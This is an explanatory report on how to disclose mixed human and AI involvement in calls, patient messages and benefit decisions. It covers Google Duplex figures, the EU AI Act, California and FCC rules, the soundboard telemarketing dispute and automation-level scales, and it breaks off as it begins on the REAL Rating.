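# Describing mixed human and AI involvement in calls, messages and decisions

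## How people and AI share a call, a message or a decision

Mixed human and AI involvement means that a person and an AI system both contribute to a single phone call, written message or decision. A call-centre worker may read out sentences that software puts on the screen, or a doctor may send a patient a reply that a language model drafted. In some public offices, a model now recommends who should get a benefit and an employee confirms the recommendation. The recipient hears one voice or reads one signature, and usually cannot tell from it what the human and the AI each did.

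Three parties matter besides the software. The recipient is the person who gets the call, reads the message or is subject to the decision. The operator is the person who speaks, sends, reviews or supervises alongside the AI. The deploying organisation is the company or public body that chose to use the AI, and it sets the operator's working conditions, such as how many cases to complete in a day.

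Good figures on how common this is are scarce, since many come from firms with something to sell. According to ContactBabel's *The Inner Circle Guide to AI-Enabled Agent Assistance* (2026), 21% of US contact centres use AI to help agents during live calls, and a further 72% plan to within two years. A vendor of such software sponsored the guide, and plans are easy to report, so the 21% deserves more weight than the 72%. For written messages, usage logs in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) show that 75 health professionals at a large New York health system used the AI's drafts 19.4% of the time. Those logs end in August 2024, and models have improved a great deal since.

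### Three arrangements and the handover

In an AI-scripted interaction, a person speaks or sends words that an AI composed. Equitable Growth (2026), a US economic research organisation, describes call-centre software of this kind, which tracks the tone, emotion and content of a live call and suggests what the worker should say next. The same software often monitors the worker's performance, which gives the worker a reason to follow its suggestions.

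The best-documented example comes from text chat. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 customer service agents on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, over four weeks in early 2024. Alibaba gave a random half of them an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Its text appeared in a box that only the agent could see, and the agent could send it with one click, edit it first, or ignore it. Agents used the AI's text in about 21.5% of chats, and they sent it unchanged roughly three times as often as they edited it. Of the agents with access, 17.9% never used the suggestions, while 6.2% used them in every chat. Two customers in the same queue with the same complaint could therefore get quite different mixtures of human and AI writing.

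An AI-assisted interaction is one in which a person composes or decides, and an AI contributes part of the work. The existence of an AI draft is little evidence of how much the AI contributed to the final message. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports a Dutch trial in which 100 clinicians sent 919 messages and chose to start from the AI's draft in 58% of them. Only 43% of those replies, or about a quarter of all the messages sent, kept more than a tenth of the suggested text. In one example, the draft told a patient with norovirus to wait three weeks before sending a stool sample. The clinician wrote back with sympathy, advised waiting four weeks, and explained what would follow if the result was high. Although AI did produce a draft, a notice saying so would have been misleading about the advice, which came from the clinician.

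In a human-supervised interaction, the AI speaks, writes or decides while a person can watch, correct or take over. Google used this arrangement to train Duplex, a service that phones businesses for its users in a human-sounding voice. Leviathan and Matias (2018) explain in *Google Duplex* that experienced operators monitored live calls whenever the system entered a new field and could change its behaviour as it spoke. The operators stopped supervising once the system performed well enough.

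Handovers are harder to describe because the arrangement changes partway through the conversation. Taobao's customers first talk to a chatbot, and if it fails to solve the problem, a human agent can take over in the same chat window. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023), in *More Than a Bot*, call this combination of AI and employees behind a single interface a "hybrid service agent". Any one-line description of such a conversation is wrong about some part of it. The AI can also influence the conversation after it stops contributing text. Alibaba's assistant worked only in the opening stage of a chat, yet Ni and colleagues found that agents who had it also replied faster in the later stages, and that their customers wrote shorter and simpler messages.

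The differences between these arrangements depend more on what the human agent does than on the technology. A chat is AI-scripted if the agent sends the AI's suggested reply unchanged, and AI-assisted if the agent rewrites the same suggestion. The organisation deploying the tool may know which one it bought but not how its agents use it.

### Google Duplex in 2019

Duplex is a useful example because Google reported how often humans were involved in its calls. Google told The New York Times that about 25% of Duplex calls started with a human caller, and that a human intervened at some point in about 15% "of those that began with an automated system" (*Google’s Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)*, 2019).

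If 25% of calls began with a person, the other 75% began with the AI. A person stepped in on 15% of the calls that began with the AI, or about 11% of all calls. The AI handled the other 85% of them alone, or about 64% of all calls (0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375).

The better estimate of the fully automated share is 64%, because the Times got its figures directly from Google and explicitly applied the 15% to the calls that the AI began. Gizmodo followed the Times and arrived at "just over 60 per cent". Some outlets applied the 15% to all calls instead. 9to5Google wrote that around 15% of all Duplex calls needed human intervention, and Futurism used similar wording. That reading gives a fully automated share of 100 − 25 − 15, or 60%. It would mean that people intervened in one in five of the calls that the AI began, which is the rate Scientific American gave for Duplex's early testing. The two estimates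 differ by about four percentage points, and in both a large minority of calls involved a person.

Even 64% could be too high as a measure of calls with no human role, because the figure, as Google worded it, counts interventions. A call would still count as automated if an operator listened throughout but never needed to act.

Telling restaurants to expect an "AI call" would have been false for a quarter of the calls and only partly true for another 11%, while "human call" would have been false for most of them. In the newspaper's own tests, people made three of the four bookings the reporters completed, and recipients had little evidence of who or what was calling. At a Thai restaurant in Albany, California, the caller ID read "Google Assistant", but the caller was a man with an Irish accent. Asked whether he was a robot, he laughed and truthfully said he was not. He worked in a call centre.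 At a Korean restaurant, the caller correctly introduced itself as Google's automated booking service. When the manager asked whether there would be children in the party, it replied that it was booking for a client and was not sure. The manager said afterwards that it was like a real person talking.

Google told Android Authority, for *Google Duplex callers are sometimes actually humans* (2019), that the system ran checks before each call, such as whether the name on the reservation looked like a prank and whether the phone number came from outside the United States. If a result was doubtful, the task went to a person. The restaurant could not see the checks that determined whether a person or the AI called.

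The 2019 mixture no longer applies. In 2020 Google reported in *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier* that 99% of calls were entirely automated, and promised that it always discloses the automated system. A simple label works for nearly all calls from a service like that. Google still phones shops for its users through a newer feature (Google, 2025). The harder cases are now those where organisations deliberately keep a person in the process.

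### Three running cases

Three invented cases, each close to a documented practice, show the difficulty. In none of them does anyone mention the AI to the recipient.

Case A is a phone call. A broadband company's AI voice rings a customer whose contract is about to end, confirms her identity and explains the new price. Two minutes in, she asks whether she can leave without paying a fee. The software cannot settle that, so a human agent comes on the line. For the remaining six minutes, the software continues to transcribe the call and puts suggested lines on the agent's screen, most of which the agent reads word for word. The agent may depart from the lines and may waive the fee up to a fixed sum. However, the company scores agents on call length, and reading the suggested lines is quicker than composing a reply. The call starts as human-supervised, passes through a handover, and ends as AI-scripted.

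In Case B, a patient writes through her clinic's website that a new blood-pressure tablet makes her dizzy, and asks whether to keep taking it. A language model reads her message and her record and drafts four paragraphs. A clinician with forty messages to clear looks at the draft for about twenty seconds, changes the greeting, and sends it under their own name. The clinician is free to rewrite or discard the draft. The message is closer to AI-scripted, because the AI composed everything except the greeting, though the clinic would probably call it AI-assisted. Making a habit of such quick checks is also risky. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots almost always needed to edit the drafts before sending them.

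Case C is a benefit decision. A model compares a claimant's application with wage records, finds a slight difference in income, and recommends refusal with a page of reasons. A caseworker sees the recommendation before opening the file, spends five minutes on it, and confirms. To overrule the model, the caseworker must write new reasons, while confirming takes one click. The refusal letter carries only the agency's name. Officially, the caseworker decides and the AI assists, but if caseworkers hardly ever overrule the model, the arrangement is effectively human-supervised.

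Nevada's process for unemployment appeals is close to Case C, but the AI is used one stage later. The state's employment department uses a Google-run tool for appeals against decisions on unemployment benefits. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes the steps. The department holds the hearing by video and transcribes it. The AI compares the transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law, then recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim. An official called an appeals referee verifies the recommended decision. State officials told Gizmodo that this cuts the time a referee needs to write a ruling from several hours to five minutes in some cases. Associated Press' *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026) reports that disappointing accuracy delayed the launch.

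In its own account, published by NASCIO (2025), the association of US state technology chiefs, the state calls the approach "resolutely human-centered". Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, told The Nevada Independent that reviewers could put too much trust in the AI's decision. Five minutes is consistent with either view, because a referee who sat through the hearing may need no longer to check a sound draft, but could also skim a bad one in about that time. Other US states are also bringing AI into benefit programmes, and Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) warns that a small mismatch in reported income can cause people to lose benefits they are entitled to.

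### Disclosure and accountability

An opinion column in The Nevada Independent makes three complaints about the appeals tool: claimants might not know that an AI is writing the ruling, they cannot opt out, and if the answer is wrong, they may never learn why. A notice at the top of the ruling would address the first complaint but not the other two.

Disclosure is what the organisation tells the recipient about how people and software produced the interaction. Accountability is about who must explain the result, correct it and pay for any harm. Either can exist without the other. The clinic in Case B could accept full responsibility for every message and never mention AI. The agency in Case C could print "prepared with AI" on each letter but employ nobody who can explain a refusal. Accountability can also be divided, for example if the clinician owes the patient an explanation and the clinic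 pays for the harm.

A recipient may want to know at least three things: who is listening, who chose the words and who can change the outcome. ContactBabel remarks that callers are unlikely to realise that an AI is following the conversation, and counts this as an advantage because they then speak naturally. Who chose the words affects how much a recipient should read into an apology or a piece of advice. As for who can change the outcome, 87% of the 3,566 customers surveyed by Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, said that companies using generative AI for customer service must provide access to a human agent. Presumably they want that agent to have some power to help. The cases compare as follows on these three points.

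| | Case A: the call | Case B: the message | Case C: the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who listens or reads | The AI throughout; the agent after two minutes | The AI reads the message and record; the clinician skims the draft | The AI reads the application and wage records; the caseworker looks at the file for five minutes |
| Who chose the words | The AI, apart from the agent's departures | The AI, apart from the greeting | The AI |
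| Who can change the outcome | The agent, up to a fixed sum | The clinician | The caseworker, at the price of extra work |

The table omits the remaining question, who is accountable for the result, because observation can't answer it. A reader could establish everything in the table from a recording of the call or a log of the edits, but not whether the agent or the broadband company should put right a wrong statement about the fee. Somebody has to assign that responsibility by law, contract or company policy.

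There are four positions on what recipients should get. The first is a yes-or-no label for whether an interaction counts as AI, with a threshold to sort mixed cases. The second is a graded scale, with levels ordered by increasing AI involvement. The third is a role-by-role description of who wrote, who spoke, who reviewed and who decided. The fourth is a named person, instead of a label, who must answer for the result. The first three are forms of disclosure and the fourth is a form of accountability, so an organisation could combine the fourth with any of the others.

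## The case for a yes-or-no label

The best argument for a yes-or-no label is that people can understand it quickly. Someone who answers the phone has only a second or two to take in a label before the conversation starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) suggest a spoken notice that fits into that time: "This is an AI-powered assistant". The listener can understand it without knowing anything about drafts, reviewers or handovers.

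Such a rule is also easy to enforce. An inspector can call a company, hear a synthetic voice and note whether the notice came first, without reading logs or interviewing agents. This matters when penalties are large, and fines under the EU's rule can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

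A yes-or-no label also leaves little room for vague wording. On a five-level scale, a company could argue for level two when level three was closer to the truth, but with only two values it has to give the notice, stay silent or lie. The European Commission explicitly rules out several half-measures: calling the system an "assistant", stating only that it "uses LLMs" (large language models), or putting the disclosure only in the terms and conditions. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks.

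A yes-or-no label suits an almost fully automated service, as Duplex had become by 2020. In mixed cases, whether the label applies depends on a threshold. In the Dutch trial of AI-drafted replies to patients, the share of messages that need the label is 58% if "AI" means that the clinician started from an AI draft, and about 25% if it means that more than a tenth of the AI's text survived.

Every yes-or-no rule contains a threshold of this kind, even if its drafters never stated it. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have set quite different thresholds.

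### Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required the developers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI system. The Commission issued its guidelines on the article two weeks earlier. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

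Whether the disclosure duty applies to a mixed case depends on the word "directly", which the European Commission explains in paragraph 30(iii). The duty doesn't cover customer service agents who use AI tools to help them communicate, because a person stands between the AI and the customer. It also doesn't cover AI output that another person passes on. However, a company isn't exempt merely because a human could intervene or review the output. If a service mixes AI and human responses, the company must disclose which outputs came from the AI, unless they were "properly reviewed and sent by humans as the main interlocutors".

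The threshold therefore depends on who delivers the words and, in blended services, on how well that person checked them, not on how much of the text the AI wrote.

In Case A, the AI voice that calls the broadband customer must identify itself at the start, even though a human agent is on standby, because that agent might never intervene. It is less clear whether the duty continues after the handover. A person is now speaking with the help of an AI tool, which suggests that the duty has ended. But the call as a whole mixes AI and human speech, and an agent who reads out suggested lines to keep the call short has hardly reviewed them. The view that the duty has ended seems to fit the text better, because the software no longer communicates with the customer directly. She would then get one notice, which is accurate for the first two minutes of an eight-minute call.

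The European Commission recommends spoken reminders in longer calls, particularly when the AI's role changes. A careful company could use the handover to explain that a person has taken over and that software is suggesting what to say. But the guidelines list spoken reminders as one of several suitable techniques, and a company could comply without them.

Case B depends on what it means to review the draft "properly". The clinician plays an active part, because nothing reaches the patient until the clinician presses send. Paragraph 30 gives no test for a proper review, but the Commission does not count superficial checks of published text, which a different part of Article 50 covers. A twenty-second review looks superficial, because if the draft's four paragraphs come to 250 words, the clinician would have to read 750 words a minute, about three times the normal adult speed.

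The result is awkward because the patient should get a notice only if her clinician was careless, even though the model, the draft and the website are the same either way. The duty also falls on the software's developer, who has to design the notice in advance and can't control how long a clinician spends on each message.

Case C falls outside Article 50(1) because the claimant never exchanges anything with the model. A separate duty in Article 26(11) is aimed at cases like this one. An organisation using a high-risk system that makes decisions about people, or assists in making them, must inform those people. That is also a yes-or-no label, but with a much lower threshold, since assistance is enough.

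Article 50(1) has a second threshold. A developer can leave out the notice if the AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission interprets this exception as covering only situations that leave "almost no doubt". General awareness that chatbots exist is not enough, and a human-sounding voice counts against the exception. The broadband company in Case A could hardly rely on it.

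For AI agents that run errands, the notice must also identify the person the agent is acting for. An automated Duplex call would have to give both pieces of information today, but the man with the Irish accent who called the Thai restaurant for Google would not have to give either under this article.

### The EU's experiment with grades

The EU also tried a finer distinction than yes or no. The first draft of its Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, from December 2025, separated "fully AI-generated" content from "AI-assisted" content, but the second draft removed that distinction. The code sets out voluntary measures for marking and labelling AI content such as deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and published text. It does not cover live conversations under Article 50(1), for which companies choose their own methods.

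Article 50(4) of the Act suggests a reason for using a yes-or-no label. Whoever publishes a deepfake must disclose that AI "generated or manipulated" it, and the duty is the same in both cases. A publisher who tried to determine whether an image was fully generated or only AI-assisted would gain nothing legally and would risk choosing the wrong category.

The final Code of June 2026 keeps part of the distinction by offering separate icons for generated and modified content. These icons describe what the AI did to the content, which is easier to establish than how much it contributed. For example, an editor knows whether there was an original photograph. Case B has no original to compare with, so the icons would be of little help to the clinic even if the Code applied to private messages.

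### Thresholds in the United States

California has two relevant laws. The older one, from 2018, bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It defines a bot as an automated online account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. The definition depends on the share of automated activity but doesn't specify a percentage, so a company could have employees write a few of the account's messages and then argue that the rest do not amount to substantially all. It is also unclear whether a message that an AI wrote and an employee sent with one click is "the result of a person".

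The newer law, AB 1609, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It passed in the same year that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) said of generative AI chatbots that "everybody hates them". PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that businesses with more than $500 million in revenue must try to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes or book a call back. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a bill tracker's summary, adds that these businesses may not present a chatbot as human and must disclose it if a reasonable person might be misled. The two accounts disagree about the maximum penalty per violation, which PYMNTS gives as $5,000 and GovBuddy as $10,000.

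An agent who reads out an AI's lines would very likely count as a human under this law. The California Assembly's *AB 1609* (2026), an analysis of the April version of the bill, defines a customer service agent as a natural person who serves customers as the business's employee, contractor or representative. This definition depends on who the person is and whom they work for, so the agent in Case A meets it even though they read every word from the screen.

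This lets companies comply cheaply by connecting the customer to a person within 15 minutes while the software continues to supply the answers. PYMNTS reports that the customer service software companies Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building the handover to a human into their AI products. The law may therefore make calls like Case A more common.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services, proposed a third kind of threshold in August 2024. Its definition of an "AI-generated call" (Federal Register, 2024) covers outbound calls that use AI to produce "voice or text content to communicate with a called party". Read literally, that could include the lines on the agent's screen in Case A. The FCC probably did not intend this, since it said it wanted to exclude AI tools "that consumers never interact with". The proposed notice at the start of a call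 is narrower than the definition and would apply only to callers who use an AI-generated voice.

The FCC seemed unsure of its own definition. It asked the public whether the definition covered too much or too little, whether one was needed at all, and whether a special tone or an icon should accompany the notice. It also proposed to exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities from its consent and identification rules when they use an artificial voice to make calls. In these calls, a person chooses every word and a machine speaks them, the reverse of a call in which a person reads an AI-written script. A label that depends on the voice would mislead listeners about who chose the words, even though it would describe the sound accurately.

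No final rule appears to have followed, and the FCC may be moving in the other direction. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reported in October that the agency was considering a request to loosen its rules on political robocalls, including those with AI voices. California has long had a narrower rule. According to the California Assembly's summary, the person who introduces a prerecorded message must ask whether the listener agrees to hear it, and must say if the voice is artificial.

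The table shows how the four thresholds apply to the first two cases, assuming that the broadband company and the clinic are large enough for AB 1609 to cover them.

| Rule | What makes it "AI" | Case A before the handover | Case A after the handover | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | The AI itself exchanges words with the recipient | Label | Probably no label | Depends on whether the clinician's check was proper |
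| California, 2018 bot law | All or substantially all of an online account's activity is not a person's | Outside the law, as a phone call | Outside the law | Outside the law, with no sale or vote at stake |
| California, AB 1609 | A chatbot that a reasonable person might take for a human | Label, if the law reaches calls that the company makes | No label | Probably no label |
| FCC proposal | An AI-generated voice on an outbound call | Label | No further label | Outside the proposal, as a website message |

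The rules are mostly consistent about the AI voice, but none clearly requires a label for the six minutes when a person reads the AI's lines.

### The soundboard dispute

The strongest evidence for a simple threshold comes from a dispute about telemarketing that began before call centres used language models. Soundboard software lets an agent listen to a customer, reply by playing recorded clips and break in with their own voice. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes keys for stock responses such as "I understand" and "exactly". Some systems had a recorded statement that the agent was a real person using audio clips.

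In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, banned most telemarketing calls that deliver a prerecorded message unless the consumer has agreed in writing. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote in *Soundboard Association v. U.S. Federal Trade Commission* (2017) that this requirement made such robocalls "prohibitively expensive". Companies that used soundboard software therefore stood to lose a lot of money if the ban applied to them.

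One of them, Call Assistant, asked the FTC's staff in 2009 whether the ban covered its calls. The D.C. Circuit's *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) reports that the company said its agents heard every word the customer spoke, decided on each response and could interrupt any recording. The staff replied that the ban did not cover such calls, because a live agent controlled what the customer heard, but that this opinion applied only to companies whose practice matched the description. The exemption thus depended on the degree of human involvement, which a finer-grained disclosure rule would also have to measure.

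Over the next seven years, the practice came to differ from the description. Consumers complained that the recorded answers didn't fit their questions, that no live person came on when they asked for one, and that calls ended when they asked a question. The staff also found that some companies routinely had one agent handle several conversations at once. Companies sued by consumers were citing the 2009 letter as a defence.

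At a meeting in February 2016, representatives of a telemarketing trade group acknowledged to FTC staff that agents frequently handled several calls at once. One of them said that no call centre would use soundboard technology if the FTC limited agents to one call at a time, because it would not be cost effective. The admission deserves a lot of weight because the trade group had good reason to deny this. The FTC had granted the exemption because each caller had an agent's attention, but companies were buying the software to divide that attention among more callers.

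In November 2016 the staff withdrew the exemption, effective May 2017. They cited the abuses and the plain wording of the rule, which covers any outbound telemarketing call that "delivers a prerecorded message". From then on, a telemarketing call that played a recording counted as a robocall, however attentive the agent was.

The Soundboard Association, which represents companies that make and use the technology, sued in January 2017. It argued that the FTC should have consulted the public first, and that the rule violated free speech by treating calls to past donors more leniently than calls to new ones. The Department of Justice noted in its *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2019) that the association did not argue that the staff had misread the rule. The district court rejected both of the association's arguments. In April 2018 the appeals court vacated that ruling and dismissed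 the case because the letter gave only the staff's opinion, and courts can review only an agency's final action. One of the three judges dissented. The full court declined to rehear the case, and the association's petition to the Supreme Court failed.

The courts therefore left the stricter reading in place, and no appeals court decided whether it was correct. After the dismissal, the FTC (2018) told marketers that its staff still regarded soundboard calls as robocalls. Berg (2022), in *9th Circ. Won't Revive Suit Over FTC Robocall 'Soundboard'*, reports that the Ninth Circuit refused to revive another challenge, which a call centre operator had brought in the western United States. The judges found that the operator had provided "virtually no information" about how it used or planned to use the technology.

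The FCC reached the same result under a separate law on telephone calls. NorthStar Alarm Services had asked it to exempt all soundboard calls or, failing that, those in which the agent handles only one call at a time, according to *FCC Solicits Comments on NorthStar Soundboard Technology Petition*. The narrower exemption would have excluded the worst abuse, in which an agent handles several calls at once. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, replied that human interaction was irrelevant because the law also covered some autodialled calls that connect to a live agent. The FCC's consumer bureau denied the petition in December 2020. According to the law firm Mintz (2021), the bureau reasoned that the calls use prerecorded messages even though a human must select the clips.

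Two agencies considered basing the threshold on human involvement but based it on the recording instead. One of them had tried a human-involvement threshold for seven years. This is good evidence that companies will reduce the human part of a call if an exemption depends on it and nobody is checking. It is weaker evidence about how often they do so, because complaints don't show what share of calls is affected. The association blamed a few bad actors who were breaking the industry's own code of conduct.

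Telemarketers also had more to lose from the consent requirement than they would from a label. A telemarketer that needs written consent before calling loses most of its potential customers, but announcing an AI would lose it only the people who hang up. Telemarketers should therefore be less tempted to stretch the definition of a human call under a labeling rule, though some temptation would remain.

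### Different calls under one label

The usual objection to a threshold is that it treats very different calls alike. Suppose the broadband company from Case A makes three kinds of call. In the first, an AI speaks and nobody is listening. In the second, an AI speaks while an operator follows only that call and can step in to waive the fee. In the third, a person with no power over the fee reads out the AI's lines. A label based on the voice would mark the first two as "AI" and leave the third unlabelled, even though only the second involves a person who can waive the fee.

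The soundboard rule had the same defect. It applied to companies whose agents gave each caller their full attention. According to the association, it also affected agents who used the clips to do the job because customers would otherwise struggle to understand them due to an accent or a disability.

Defenders of the label can reply that it only needs to show whether the voice on the line is a machine's, and that other rules can deal with the rest. AB 1609, for example, pairs the disclosure with a right to reach a person. Defenders can also argue that any finer distinction depends on facts that the company knows and the customer can't observe, such as how many calls the operator is following. Call Assistant won an exemption in 2009 with its description of its agents, and the FTC's staff didn't withdraw it until 2016.

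That reply is persuasive for calls, although a regulator could have enforced NorthStar's limit of one call per agent, because call-centre software can log how many conversations each agent has open. The regulator would have needed inspectors and access to the logs, but that is a problem of money more than of principle. For an AI voice under supervision, a rule that ignores the supervisor is still the safer choice, because otherwise a company could have one employee supervise thirty calls and describe them all as human.

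The reply is much less persuasive for written messages. Readers can't tell whether a clinician or a model wrote a paragraph, so the threshold has to depend on something they can't see, such as the quality of the review in the EU's guidelines. Enforcing that threshold requires the logs and judgements that the yes-or-no label was supposed to make unnecessary. A clinic could avoid the problem by labelling every message that began as an AI draft, but the label would then also cover messages that the clinician had almost entirely rewritten.

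The EU and California require a notice when a machine is talking, but not when a person is. A customer who hears no notice may reasonably conclude that the person on the line chose the words, which would be mostly wrong for the last six minutes of Case A.

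## The case for a numbered scale of AI involvement

No yes-or-no rule clearly covers the last six minutes of Case A. A graded scale could place them between a call that an AI makes alone and one that a human agent makes without help. The disclosure would still be short, because a level is a single number, and a regulator could attach stricter duties to higher levels.

Engineers have used such scales for almost fifty years, mainly to decide how much of a job a machine should do. Proposals to show the numbers to the public are much newer. Unlike the engineers, a customer who answers the phone has no definitions at hand to explain what each number means.

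### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Most later scales build on one from underwater engineering. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. A person at the surface could steer the arm directly, or give the computer a short job, such as unscrewing a nut, and take back control if it went wrong. Their ten-level scale describes the range of possible arrangements. The table uses the later wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

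| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Chooses one and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses among them and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Follows the suggestion or ignores it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
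| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Can stop the action in that time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer decides to | May never find out |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Nothing |

Up to level 6, the levels differ in how much say the person has before the computer acts. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards. The person in the table is always the one working with the computer. Sheridan and Verplank had no reason to include a recipient, because operating a submersible doesn't involve one.

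### Utah's acne prescriptions

A trial of AI prescribing in Utah suits this scale well because the physician's role shrinks in planned steps. In October 2026 the state authorised Nolla Health to let an AI issue first prescriptions for acne to adults who scan their faces with an app. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

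The first stage is level 5, because a prescription reaches the patient only if the physician approves it. The second is level 7, because the AI prescribes by itself and the physician always learns of it afterwards. The trial skips level 6, at which the physician would have a limited time to stop a prescription before it went out. The third stage fits level 8 best, because the physician sees a routine prescription only by sampling it. But the company says that a physician will also review every case involving a side effect or an escalation. If the app decides what to escalate, that part is closer to level 9.

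Published accounts of the trial disagree on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews in the second stage. According to the company's own description, summarised in Lund's *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage, every case is reviewed "at least weekly" in the second, and a 10% sample is reviewed each month in the third. None of these differences changes the level, so the scale can still be applied when the facts are uncertain. However, level 7 therefore covers both a physician who reads about a bad reaction the next day and one who reads about it a week later.

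The steps between levels are also unequal. Moving from level 5 to level 7 removes the physician's power to stop a prescription in advance. Moving from 7 to 8 is half as large a change on the scale, but with a 10% sample it would leave about nine in ten routine prescriptions unread. No patient has reached that point yet. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months from the day the AI becomes available. ASCO AI in Oncology gives the end date as 5 October 2027, which implies a start date of 5 October 2026. The first two stages last at least four and eight weeks, so the third can't begin before 28 December 2026.

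To move up a stage, the company needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, and no serious adverse events. The agreement target looks easy, since the company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations before the trial. The safety target is more demanding but hard to test on so few people. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence).

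The level also leaves out what the AI is allowed to do. Nolla's system chooses only from preapproved treatments, doesn't offer oral medicines and doesn't treat severe acne. An AI that could prescribe any drug would be at the same level if a physician reviewed its work the same way.

Utah is now considering a shorter scale for medical AI in general. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law of 24 November with three classes. An "assistive" system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A "directive" system may act before the provider's review if it follows an approved protocol. An "integrated autonomous" system diagnoses patients and prescribes or gives treatment with no meaningful review. The draft counts a review as meaningful only if the provider evaluates "the specific output for the specific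 individual" before it reaches the patient. Nolla's first stage would probably be assistive. The second could be directive if the state accepts its safety protocol as an approved one. The third is hard to distinguish from the autonomous class for any patient outside the sample.

### A separate level for each function

By 2000 Sheridan no longer thought a single number was enough. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and gave each its own level of automation. A system can be highly automated in one function and hardly at all in another.

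In the last six minutes of Case A, the software gathers information by transcribing the call and analyses it to work out what the customer wants, so both of these functions are highly automated. The decision about what to say is at a middle level, because the software suggests one line and the agent may ignore it. The action is at the lowest level because a person does the speaking, and it is the only one of the four functions that the customer hears.

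Case C has a different profile. The model compares the application with wage records and recommends refusal, but the caseworker must click to make the decision. Gathering and analysis are therefore again highly automated. If the agency switched off the recommendation but kept the comparison, the caseworker would decide alone, and only the third level would fall. From a single number, a reader could tell that something had changed, but not which part.

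Four numbers describe these cases much better than one, but they lose the brevity that made a scale attractive and are nearly a role-by-role description.

### The driving levels

The most familiar scale is SAE J3016, a standard for automated driving from the engineering body SAE International. At level 0 the driver does all the driving, although the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. A level 1 car helps with either steering or speed, and a level 2 car controls both. At level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, until it signals the driver to take over. A level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody responds, but it drives itself only in the places and conditions its maker has specified. A level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could.

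The most important boundary lies between levels 2 and 3. At level 2 the driver must watch the road all the time, even while the car steers and brakes. At level 3 the system watches the road, and the driver may look away but must be ready to take over on request. The two cars could behave identically for an hour on a quiet motorway, even though the driver is responsible for noticing a stopped lorry at level 2 and the system is at level 3.

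Numbering the levels of driving automation is useful because drivers can tell from the number what they have to do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's AI agents by risk, cites these levels as proof that regulation and industry practice can be based on such a scale. Lawmakers can refer to a level when they decide, for example, who pays after a crash.

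Someone who receives a phone call has no such task. The nearest equivalent would be a level that indicates what she may do next, such as ask for a person or check the advice elsewhere. None of the existing scales has such levels.

Under J3016, the manufacturer assigns the level according to how it designed the system, without measuring what drivers do. If the driver of a level 2 car falls asleep, it's still a level 2 car. In Case B, where the clinician glances at a draft for twenty seconds, it's similarly unclear whether the level should describe the review the clinic designed or the one that took place. The clinic can state what it designed without any monitoring, but the patient depends on the review that took place.

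### The REAL Rating

In October 2026, the non-profit Real Good AI proposed the closest thing to a J3016 for disclosure. In *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating*, Goumiri, Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) compare their scale to the driving levels and argue that yes-or-no labels can't describe how people now make things with AI. The scale also has six levels and is meant for text, images, audio, video and software.

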